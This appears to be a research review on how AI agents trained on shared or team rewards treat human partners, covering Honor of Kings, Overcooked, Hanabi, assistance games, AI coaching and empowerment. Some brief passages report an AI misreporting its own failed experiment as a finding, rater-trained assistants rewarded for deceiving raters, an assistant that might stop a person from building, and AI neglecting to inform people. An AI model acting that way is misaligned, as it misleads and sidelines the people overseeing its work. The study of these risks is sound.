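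2. A copy of Wukong then trains alongside the same model. The gain is what the player goes on to achieve after the agent's action, minus the baseline.
3. A second network learns the typical size of the positive gains in each situation.
4. Training makes an action more likely if it helps the team to win or brings the player more than the typical gain.
5. In half of the training, all the teammates are agents, so that the copy doesn't forget how to win.

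In symbols, the weight on an action is

A + α (Gᴴ − V₀ − D)

where A is how much better the action is than average for the agent's original reward, Gᴴ is what the player achieves, V₀ is the baseline and D is the typical positive gain. Gao and colleagues set α to 2. Suppose a player would achieve goals worth 5 with the original Wukong and achieves 7 with the new agent. The gain is 2. If the typical gain in that situation is 1.5, the person's goals add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the weight on the action.

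It's less clear why this works better than adding the goals. The baseline and the typical gain don't depend on the agent's action, so subtracting them doesn't change the average update. The same is true of the solo scores that Li and colleagues subtracted for their Thinker. Gao and colleagues also describe a filter that leaves out actions with no positive gain, which does change the average update. The improvement probably comes from this filter or from less noisy updates.

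Whatever the reason, people did much better on their own goals and enjoyed the games more:

| Average result | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
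| Enjoyment, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

With the new agent, the ordinary players got a higher average MVP score than the top players did with Wukong.

The fall in win rate is small enough to be due to chance. If each group split its 300 games evenly between the two agents, the fall is eight games out of 150 for the top players and six for the others. But the new agent also won slightly less often in simulations with 10,000 games per agent, so the fall is probably real. Gao and colleagues could reduce it by having the agent help its teammate only when the team was likely to win, but the teammate then achieved less.

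The ratings may slightly overstate the new agent's advantage over Wukong. Participants were told in the instructions that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong had never learned to do this, so some of its low ratings may reflect disappointment. But the players' own results also improved, and these don't depend on their expectations.

### High scores and disliked partners

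People can also dislike a partner that can't take over their part of the task. In the card game Hanabi, players stack cards in the right order for a team score of up to 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, so each relies on a small set of permitted hints from the other. Even a very skilled player can't easily make up for a weak partner, because players can't give themselves hints.

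Other-Play, a training method designed to work with unfamiliar partners, produced one of the best learned Hanabi agents. The 2021 paper *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* reports that this agent averaged 15.8 points with members of a board game club. The best agents with hand-written rules had averaged 15 with people, but people still considered rule-based agents better teammates. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17, though they may have been more experienced than the people who played with the agents.

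Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied what makes people like an agent. They first measured a range of agents in games with other agents, then had 241 people play with some of them. The score a person and an agent earned together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors were how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated agents, and how often it made moves that were clearly good or bad given what it knew. For example, discarding a card that the agent knows it could play is clearly bad.

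A partner that makes confusing moves is unpleasant to play with, even if the team scores well. A shared score doesn't measure this unpleasantness unless the confusion leads to mistakes. Adding a penalty for confusing moves might help, but a designer would first have to know which moves confuse people. Siu and colleagues hope that measures like theirs can eventually replace human opinions during training, because asking people would take far too long.

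### The reward or the training partners?

Researchers could separate the two causes by training an agent with people, or with good imitations of them, while leaving the reward unchanged. If the team then scores higher and the people on it are satisfied, the agent only needed practice with people. If the score rises but people's other goals still suffer, the problem is the reward.

An earlier Honor of Kings study comes close to this test. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) first measured how often teams of people and agents as strong as Wukong beat a team of five such agents. The mixed teams won 42% of their games with one top player, 26% with two and 8% with three. With one ordinary player, they won 23%. The people were the weaker members of these teams, but they also had no way to agree on a plan with the agents.

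The researchers then taught the agents to interpret the signals that players send on the game's map. The system turns each signal into a command with a place, something to do there and a time limit of 20 seconds. The agents learned from recorded signals what people tend to propose, then practised carrying out such commands. Finally, the agents learned to choose whichever command would earn the most reward in the game. These agents raised the win rate from 42% to 54% when teamed with one top player, and from 23% to 37% when teamed with one ordinary player.

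Simply obeying commands would not have been enough. Agents that picked commands at random won only 28% of games with a top player and 5% with an ordinary one. The better agents followed 73% of the top players' commands, about as often as top players followed one another's (75%).

These agents still played for the game's usual individual and team rewards, plus a small training reward for going where a command told them to. They got no reward for a teammate's MVP score or highlights. Their gain in win rate therefore suggests that much of the original loss came from agents never having learned to work with people. The 2024 agent helped people get what they wanted but probably won slightly less often. That tradeoff suggests a real conflict between the team's score and people's other aims, which practice alone wouldn't remove. The evidence for such a conflict would be more convincing if the researchers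 had also trained a version of Wukong alongside the model of a human player and rewarded that version only for winning.

Training partners matter in Overcooked too. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) compared agents trained with a model that imitates people and agents trained with a varied population of self-play partners, all with the same shared reward. The agents trained with the imitation model generally scored lower with real people, but people rated them higher on every question. This fits the idea that a training partner's habits affect how people feel about an agent, apart from the score, but the comparison is only suggestive because different participants rated the two kinds of agent.

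Shared reward can make an agent depend too heavily on its training partners. An agent can affect what its partner does next, and it earns reward whenever the partner does something useful. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues note that it may therefore learn odd habits, such as waiting to put an onion in the pot until its partner is standing in a particular spot. The habit works with the training partner but makes no sense to a person.

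To discourage this, they split the agent in two. A manager chooses the next job, such as fetching a dish, and learns from the team's score. A worker does the job and earns reward only for completing it, so it has no reason to wait for its partner to stand in the right place. Teams of a person and a split agent scored at least 18% higher on average than teams of a person and an ordinary agent trained with the same kind of partner. People preferred the split agent in 58% of comparisons in one study and 65% in the other, and found it easier to understand.

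In the optional kitchen that Biswas and colleagues used, more practice with people might not be enough to make agents cooperate. If passing an onion and walking around the counter earn about the same team score, an agent trained on that score has no reason to choose the plan that includes its partner. The students' low rate of exchanges could then persist unless the agent also learns from a measure of cooperation, like the bonus for constructive exchanges.

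## What does a stronger AI partner do to people's effort and skill?

People working with a stronger AI can decide that an effort isn't worth making, or lose the chance to practise. The weak learning signals that leave simulated agents idle don't apply directly to people, because no training algorithm adjusts a person after each task. In short experiments, people working with a capable AI or robot have sometimes become less attentive, and beginners have learned less when an AI did most of the work. Neither effect is universal, and some people do better with a strong partner than without one.

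Effort, skill and team performance can change in different directions. For example, a driver with satellite navigation may arrive sooner while paying less attention to road signs and learning less about the route.

### When thinking isn't worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out when a rational person would accept an AI's answer instead of solving the problem. Suppose the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q. A right answer pays V more than a wrong one, and solving the problem takes effort worth e. Compared with a certain wrong answer, accepting is worth pV and solving is worth qV − e. The person should therefore accept if

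p ≥ q − e/V

If V is 1 and e is 0.1, someone who would be right 85% of the time should accept advice that is right only 76% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting is always better. This incentive to accept advice causes trouble mainly when the AI is stronger on average but the person could do better on some cases.

Paying people an extra e/q for each correct answer they work out alone would exactly cancel this bias. Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who classified 30 distorted pictures in five minutes. The AI tended to do better on ten pictures, people did better on another ten, and they were about equal on the rest. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two earned 3 pence plus a bonus for solving a picture correctly without accepting the AI's answer.

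A 6-pence bonus offered only when the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved the results, but a 3-pence bonus on every picture encouraged people to put earning the bonus ahead of accuracy. People's willingness to think for themselves therefore depends partly on what they earn for it.

### Looking without noticing

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for it with 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In one condition, a robot had supposedly checked the boards first and marked the defects it found, while in the other the pictures had no marks.

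The robot made no mistakes in the first three blocks of 80 pictures, then missed five defects in the last block. People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups inspected nearly the whole of each board and took their time, so the people working with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

Lower motivation is only one explanation. After three blocks without a robot error, people had good reason to trust the robot, and its red marks may also have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags as quickly with a robot as alone, though they tended to report less effort.

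The robot team probably still found more defects overall. The robot marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last block, and the people working with it found an average of 3.3 of the five it missed, for a total of about 22. If people working alone found the other 19 at the same rate as those five, they would have found about 20 in total.

How software presents an AI may also affect loafing. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three interfaces for group discussions with an AI. Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing with the Roundtable interface than with the other two, but those with more flexible preferences showed no significant difference. The evidence is borderline because the published test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.056 rather than the reported 0.046.

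### Does a better robot discourage people?

In a letter-counting experiment, a robot's success discouraged people only when it reduced their chance of a prize. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, compared two groups of 60 people. Each person worked beside a robot arm for ten rounds of two minutes. With h correct answers from the person and r from the robot, the chance of winning was:

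- (h + r)/100 when the robot's work helped the person;
- (h − r + 50)/100 when it counted against the person.

Under both rules, each extra correct answer raised the person's chance by one percentage point, however well the robot did. For every ten more correct answers from the robot, people gave 0.43 fewer when its work counted against them and 0.23 more when it helped them. The increase could have been random variation, but the difference between the two groups was significant. Both effects were small.

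Dreyfuss and colleagues attribute this to disappointment. A better robot raises people's hopes of winning under the first rule, so they have more to lose by slacking. It lowers their hopes under the second rule.

The first rule is close to a shared reward, because the person benefits from everything the robot does. The result suggests that people don't slack off just because their partner is good. But the experiment deliberately kept the value of their own work constant. On a task where the partner's work can replace the person's, a better partner makes the person's work less valuable, so people might still reduce their effort.

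### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The best-known experiment on how hard people work with a strong AI is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications by the candidates' mathematical ability. They earned their usual hourly rate for about an hour's work, plus a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy. Some had no AI. Each of the others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and knew its accuracy.

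The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. These figures add the estimated effects of each AI to the average for recruiters without one:

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

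Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading description. The clearest effect is that the worse AI made people spend ten seconds longer, perhaps because they felt they had to check its advice. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal information didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

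Accuracy differed between those groups by only one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, those with the worse AI scored higher, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that difference.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to about 74%. He also doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time. The instructions described the better AI more warmly as well as stating a higher accuracy, so the wording may have contributed to the difference. No one seems to have attempted a direct replication yet.

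Dell'Acqua also models how better advice could lead to worse decisions. A correct decision earns the recruiter 1 point, and checking a candidate subtracts C points but always reveals the right answer. A rational recruiter checks only if, after the AI's advice, the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. A more accurate AI makes unchecked decisions more likely to be correct, but it leads the recruiter to check fewer candidates.

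If half the candidates are good, the model gives these accuracies for a recruiter with each AI:

| Cost of checking | With the 75% AI | With the 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.2 | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 91.0% | 92.9% |

When checking has a cost of 0.2, the recruiter leaves 68% of decisions unchecked with the better AI, up from 40% with the worse one, yet accuracy hardly changes. The worse AI has a small advantage, and only when the cost of checking is low. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so their checking was far from certain to produce the right answer.

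### Does the pair beat its better member?

More effort from the person doesn't necessarily improve the team's result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

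Combinations of people and AI often fell short of this standard on decision-making tasks but showed more promise on creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024). They tended to work better when people alone outperformed the AI, while adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the result worse. The experiments ended in mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so it would now be the stronger partner on many more tasks.

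Newer evidence suggests that people can still add something. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes. Such a group loses some of this advantage if people copy the AI. Having everyone diagnose the case before seeing the AI's answer would help prevent that.

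The experiment closest to a true shared reward used a Super Mario game. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), 110 pairs of people collected ingredients for a recipe. After six one-minute rounds, an AI replaced one member of some pairs for the next six rounds. Bonuses went to the whole team, according to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024).

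Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. In their first round together, teams with an AI collected 8% less than the unchanged teams, even though adding the solo scores gives a person and an AI about 9% more than two people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, but teams with an AI still had no visible advantage.

Part of the loss came from poor coordination. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people bumped into other players more often after the AI arrived. They also became less productive individually, and their survey answers suggested lower motivation and trust. Most people preferred a human teammate even though the AI was better at the game. But the comparison teams kept both their members, so some of the initial drop may have come from losing a familiar partner.

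The most skilled players' teams collected slightly more with an AI than before, while weaker players' teams lost the most. This may be because skilled players could adapt to the AI without losing track of their own work.

Believing that a partner is an AI can also lower a team's performance. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that teams did worse with a supposed AI teammate that a human expert was secretly controlling. The gap was not significant on easy tasks. Some of the losses in human-AI teams may therefore have little to do with the AI's ability.

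### Why joint performance favours taking over

A team's score also doesn't show whether the person is learning. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) suggest measuring how far the pair outperforms its better member separately from how the person's performance without AI changes over time. They tested these measures only in a simulation, but the distinction is useful because an assistant can improve the first while worsening the second.

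Suppose an AI succeeds with probability p and a learner with a lower probability q. Let h be the AI's share of control during practice, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the chance of success during practice is:

J = hp + (1 − h)q,  ∂J/∂h = p − q

The slope is always positive, so a reward for joint performance favours giving the AI full control. If the learner improves in proportion to the control they keep, their later chance of success alone is:

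q′ = q + g(1 − h),  ∂q′/∂h = −g

Here g is how much one practice task with full control raises the learner's chance of success. Rewarding only later performance favours leaving the learner in control.

If a learner does one practice task and then m tasks alone, and the reward counts all of them, the AI should step back during the practice task when mg is larger than p − q. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and g = 0.02, the practice is worth it if the learner will do more than 30 tasks alone. The same tradeoff made practice worthwhile for the weak agent whose partner would sometimes be absent.

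The reward has to include some tasks that the learner does alone or that need skill from both partners. If the AI will be there for every task, it can take over each time, and the learner's improvement adds nothing to the reward unless the learner eventually becomes better than the AI. Counting more future tasks doesn't change this. The reward could still be shared, since the person and the AI could both receive the learner's later solo score.

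### Steering learners towards useful practice

Stepping back completely isn't always the best way to teach, because a beginner who crashes at the first bend never gets to practise the second. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to give learners useful practice without letting them crash too often.

In ordinary shared control, the vehicle follows a blend of the learner's commands and an expert system's. Proximal State Nudging also estimates how much a learner could gain from each situation:

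learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The system steers the learner towards situations that score well on both learnability and task reward. It then helps less in the more learnable ones, so that the learner can see the effects of their own actions.

This estimate is a reasonable guess at what is worth practising, but it measures how much the assistant's help improves performance rather than how much the person learns. If a very strong assistant rescued a beginner from a spin, the estimate would be high even if the beginner learned nothing from the spin.

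In a simulated lunar lander, artificial students trained this way did better on their own than students trained with three other kinds of assistance. They also did better than students trained without help, and crashed far less during training.

Srivastava and colleagues then tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in two driving simulations lasting about an hour each. In each simulation, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blended control and ten alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

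In the racing simulation, people drove two practice laps and later drove unassisted. On the unassisted laps, the nudged group's lap times had improved about five times as much as the blended group's, but people who practised alone improved even more. The nudged group did better than the solo group on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving, and had less than half as many collisions during practice.

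In the parking simulation, people practised four times. When they later parked on their own from an unfamiliar starting angle, the nudged group had improved more than seven times as much as the blended group. The evidence of a difference was less clear for the familiar angle. The nudged group had fewer collisions during practice than the solo group, though the blended group had the fewest.

A ratio of five or seven is large partly because the blended groups improved so little. The expert system had 80% of the weight in their controls, so they had little chance to practise. These results show that heavy assistance can slow a beginner's learning. Srivastava and colleagues cite evidence from surgery, aviation and driving that people can also lose skills they already have, but a one-hour study of beginners can't test that.

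### Paying the AI for the learner's independence

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the AI's reward more directly in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, Learning to Coach, a learner tries to fly a racing drone well with whatever help is available. The AI coach's reward is how well the learner would do from that moment on if the coach stopped helping.

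That is expensive to calculate, so in training the coach earns reward whenever a simulated learner's skill rises. After each attempt, the learner improves with probability

U = sa + (1 − s)b

where s is the chance of success, a is the chance of improving after a success and b is the chance of improving after a failure. Help raises s, so it speeds up learning if a is larger than b and slows it down if b is larger.

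The model assumes that beginners learn more from their successes and skilled learners learn more from their mistakes. Suppose a beginner has a probability of improving of a = 0.3 after a success and b = 0.1 after a failure. Raising the beginner's chance of success from 20% to 80% increases the chance of improving from 14% to 26%. For a more skilled learner with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, raising the chance of success from 70% to 95% reduces the chance of improving from 16% to 11%. The coach should therefore help the beginner more and the skilled learner less.

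One weakness of this model is that skill changes mainly according to whether the attempt succeeds, even if the coach did most of the flying. A real beginner may learn less from such a success than from one they achieved alone.

In the test with people, 33 participants, nearly all with little or no drone experience, flew a simulated course. They controlled only the steering. Each flew two laps alone, then up to 15 coached laps over about 40 minutes, then two more laps alone. There were 11 people in each group:

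| Coaching method | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Help that fades according to a fixed rule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Minimal corrections to keep the drone safe and on course | 6.2% | 1.11 |

Learning to Coach was the only method whose group improved significantly on both measures. But the differences between groups weren't significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16), so the ranking is uncertain.

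The Learning to Coach study also had no group that practised alone, although solo practice produced the biggest improvement in lap time in the racing experiment. Learning to Coach may help people learn faster than other assistance does, but the study can't show that it works better than letting them practise flying alone.

Wang and colleagues describe coaching as a non-cooperative game because the learner wants to do well now, while the coach wants the learner to do well alone later. They contrast it with an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward that only the person fully knows. But many learners also want to become independent. If a learner wants to fly well alone next month, a coach that steps back is helping with that goal.

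### What people were paid for, and for how long

Most of these experiments lacked a shared reward, and all of them were short:

| Experiment | Time with the AI or robot | What people earned |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario | Six one-minute rounds | A bonus for the team's result |
| Counting letters | Ten two-minute rounds | A chance at a prize, affected by the robot's score |
| Circuit boards | One session of 320 pictures | Course credits |
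| Recruiters | About an hour | An hourly wage and a bonus for their own accuracy |
| Distorted pictures | Five minutes | Payment for their own correct answers |
| Car racing and parking | About an hour | No payment for results reported |
| Drone racing | About 40 minutes of coaching | No payment for results reported |

Only the Super Mario experiment paid people for a team result they produced with an AI, and six minutes is too short to show whether they would lose skill or stop trying over time. The recruiters had a personal reason to be accurate, which a team bonus might have weakened. The driving and drone experiments measured what people could do alone, but only right after practice, so they don't show how much of the improvement lasted.

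A better test would have people work with a stronger AI for several weeks on a task that either could do alone, and pay them for the team's result. It would measure their unaided skill before, during and well after the experiment, and compare them with people who practised without AI. Rewarding some AIs for the team's score and others for the person's later solo score would show how much the choice of reward matters.

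## What does this predict when a strong AI and weaker people share an objective?

A weak partner can become redundant when a strong one does the same job better. But a person working with an AI usually has one advantage that doesn't depend on skill, because they know what they want. The assistance game is a model built around that advantage. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward

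R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Both players know which values of θ are likely, but only the human knows the true one. The robot's reward is the human's actual reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without a separate bonus for either.

### How long does the AI need the person?

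In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone, making either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who thought only about their own two items would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

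This plan earns about 69.3 on average over all values of θ. A robot with no information would make 50 of each and earn 50. The person adds 19.3, of which 17.8 comes from the information the robot gets from their choice and only 1.5 from the items themselves. If the robot already knew θ, it would earn 67.8 by itself and the person would add only 1.5.

Newer work makes the teaching faster or easier. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the whole game exactly for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to each learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated games. Both are useful, but an assistant that learns faster also needs its teacher for less time.

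The AI may also become better than the person at acting on the person's wishes. A patient may know that they want to stay active and still not know which treatment is best for that. Suppose the AI picks the best option for the person with probability m, the person picks it with probability h, and asking them uses up c of the value of a right choice. The AI gains by asking only if

h − m > c

With h = 0.95 and c = 0.02, the AI should stop asking once m passes 0.93, even though the person is still slightly more accurate. An AI that can detect when it is unsure would do better to ask only about the unusual cases, which would narrow the person's role instead of eliminating it.

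### A builder who hides the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the assistance game to Minecraft. The person can see the plan of a house but the assistant can't, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

When trained with PPO, the assistant became the lazy agent. It learned to leave the blocks alone because its early guesses were usually wrong and the person's actions added noise to the shared reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks raised the share of the house it built from 2.2% to 3.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

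Their own method separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The system then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess engine does. The training partner was a model that imitated recorded players and planned ahead, and it built at about the same speed as people. The results with that simulated person were:

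| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the rest.

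The person still did most of the building, but this seems mainly because the assistant didn't know the plan. Agents that could see the plan completed 96% to 97% of a house in five minutes, while people completed 42%. An assistant that could work out the whole plan immediately would leave the person very little to do.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing a person who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask about unclear requests but no reason to leave any of the work to the person.

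### Tasks the AI could do alone

On a substitutable task, a person's work matters only when the AI fails, so its value shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. Often the last job left to the person is checking. If the AI is right with probability p, the person catches and fixes a fraction d of its mistakes, and checking uses up c of the value of a right result, then checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − p)d > c

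With d = 0.8 and c = 0.02, the person should keep checking until the AI is right 97.5% of the time. People's contribution should therefore first shrink to checking and then drop to nothing fairly suddenly.

The research group Epoch AI has seen both stages. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person still had to find and fix mistakes before the work could be used. But the researchers dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

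This is evidence that people hand over a task once an AI does it well enough, but shared training didn't cause the handover. Epoch wanted good charts for little effort, and any tool that provided them would have had the same effect. The staff could also move on to other work, unlike a simulated agent whose only task is the one its partner has taken over. The prediction is about people's share of a particular task, so it doesn't imply that they will have nothing to do.

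### Tasks that need both

On a complementary task, the weaker partner is the bottleneck. If the AI does its part correctly 95% of the time and the person 70%, the pair succeeds 67% of the time. Raising the person's success rate by five percentage points would add 4.75 points to the pair's, while raising the AI's by five would add 3.5. The AI therefore gains by making the person's part easier, perhaps by asking one clear question instead of sending a long report. If this raises the person's success rate to 85%, the pair's rises to 81%. But if the AI could do the person's part correctly 88% of the time, taking it over would raise the overall success rate to 84%.

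Simulated agents have done both. The chess engines that adapted to Maia left it in positions it could handle, while agents in Overcooked used more of the opportunities their partners created in the kitchen that required cooperation than in the one that didn't. Those agents couldn't change whether a kitchen required cooperation, but an AI working in an office can sometimes remove the need for it, for instance by looking up a figure it used to request from a colleague.

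A person can also be a bottleneck by answering slowly. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each task also had to wait 20 minutes for a person's answer, the wait would take up 21% of the total time with Sol and 33% with Astra. An AI could avoid most of the wait by making an assumption when nobody answers and stopping only before consequential decisions.

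Most users would probably want that. But it leaves the AI to judge which decisions are consequential, and a person who answers slowly will have a say in fewer of those decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts a similar process in institutions. If human deliberation looks like a drawback compared with a much faster algorithm, an institution can rationally remove it. The argument is about a future government around 2049, and it still needs evidence from real institutions.

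### What the objective leaves out

An AI is indifferent to aims that its objective leaves out, so they survive where they happen to help the objective or don't interfere with it. An AI that is still learning what a person wants has a reason to keep them informed, because an informed person gives better answers. That reason weakens as the AI learns, so its neglect of people should get worse over time. The decline in Avalon-M1's reports to humans fits this prediction, though Avalon-M1's training differed from an assistance game in many ways.

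Learning is a clearer case, because an AI that finishes the work sooner can leave a beginner with less practice. Designers can add learning to the reward, as they did for AI coaches, but they need a way to measure it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test in which a simulated user, often a student, asks for guidance but not the answer. A model scores well if it gives useful help without revealing the answer. This is a sensible test of whether the model respects a stated wish to learn, but it doesn't show what the model would do for a student who needs the practice and asks for the answer anyway.

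It is harder to tell when an AI has neglected a person's authority, because people often hand over decisions willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real use of language models, treats deference as harmless in itself but disempowering if, for example, it distorts the person's view of reality or leads them to judgments that don't reflect their own values. Someone who lets an AI choose a restaurant loses very little, but may lose a great deal by letting it decide whether to leave a partner based on a misleading account of the relationship.

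### Do people and assistants really share an objective?

Developers train most assistants on people's ratings or automatic task checks, rather than on a reward the assistant shares with the user. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a rater can be fooled, which rewards deception, and that rating single replies discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, where the two share a reward, fooling the person earns nothing because the reward depends on what they actually wanted.

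Task checks reward an assistant for finishing the job, usually by itself. Like some game agents, it may then ignore people because it never practised with them.

A strong AI may also overlook its own mistakes. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. When an AI and a person share a reward, both get more of it if the person catches such mistakes, so an AI trained that way would have a reason to make its work easy to check.

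People can also change their minds. The original assistance game treats θ as fixed, so the robot can eventually finish learning it. Suppose instead that a person's preference between two options has a 2% chance of flipping each week. If the AI last asked t weeks ago, the chance that its information is wrong is

½(1 − 0.96ᵗ)

This is 3.9% after two weeks and 5.8% after three. If asking reduces the value of a right choice by 5%, the AI should ask again by the third week, even if it considers only that week's choice. A person whose wishes keep changing therefore keeps a role that someone with fixed wishes would lose.

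Unlike a simulated teammate, a person can refuse the plan. They can correct the assistant, renegotiate the task or stop using the assistant. This is a good reason to expect people to fare better than lazy agents. But refusing is much easier for a hobbyist than for an employee whose firm expects everyone to work at the AI's speed.

A truly shared objective could also include the person's agency. Someone who plays Minecraft for fun may want to put the roof on themselves, and an assistant that shared their whole objective would let them. Laidlaw and colleagues' reward counted only blocks, and θ could describe only the finished house, so the assistant could not have learned from watching a player that they enjoyed building it.

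### Rewarding a person's influence

Another approach is to reward the AI for giving people more influence, without trying to guess what they want. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and H is uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about that state and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways they could choose their actions.

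If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A person shut in on one square has 0 bits of empowerment. If a robot moves some boxes so that the person can reach eight squares, they have 3 bits. But if the wind carried the person to one of eight squares at random, whatever they did, they would have 0 bits again.

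Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with guessing the person's goal. In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks:

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guess between two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guess between two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
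| Guess among all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increase the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

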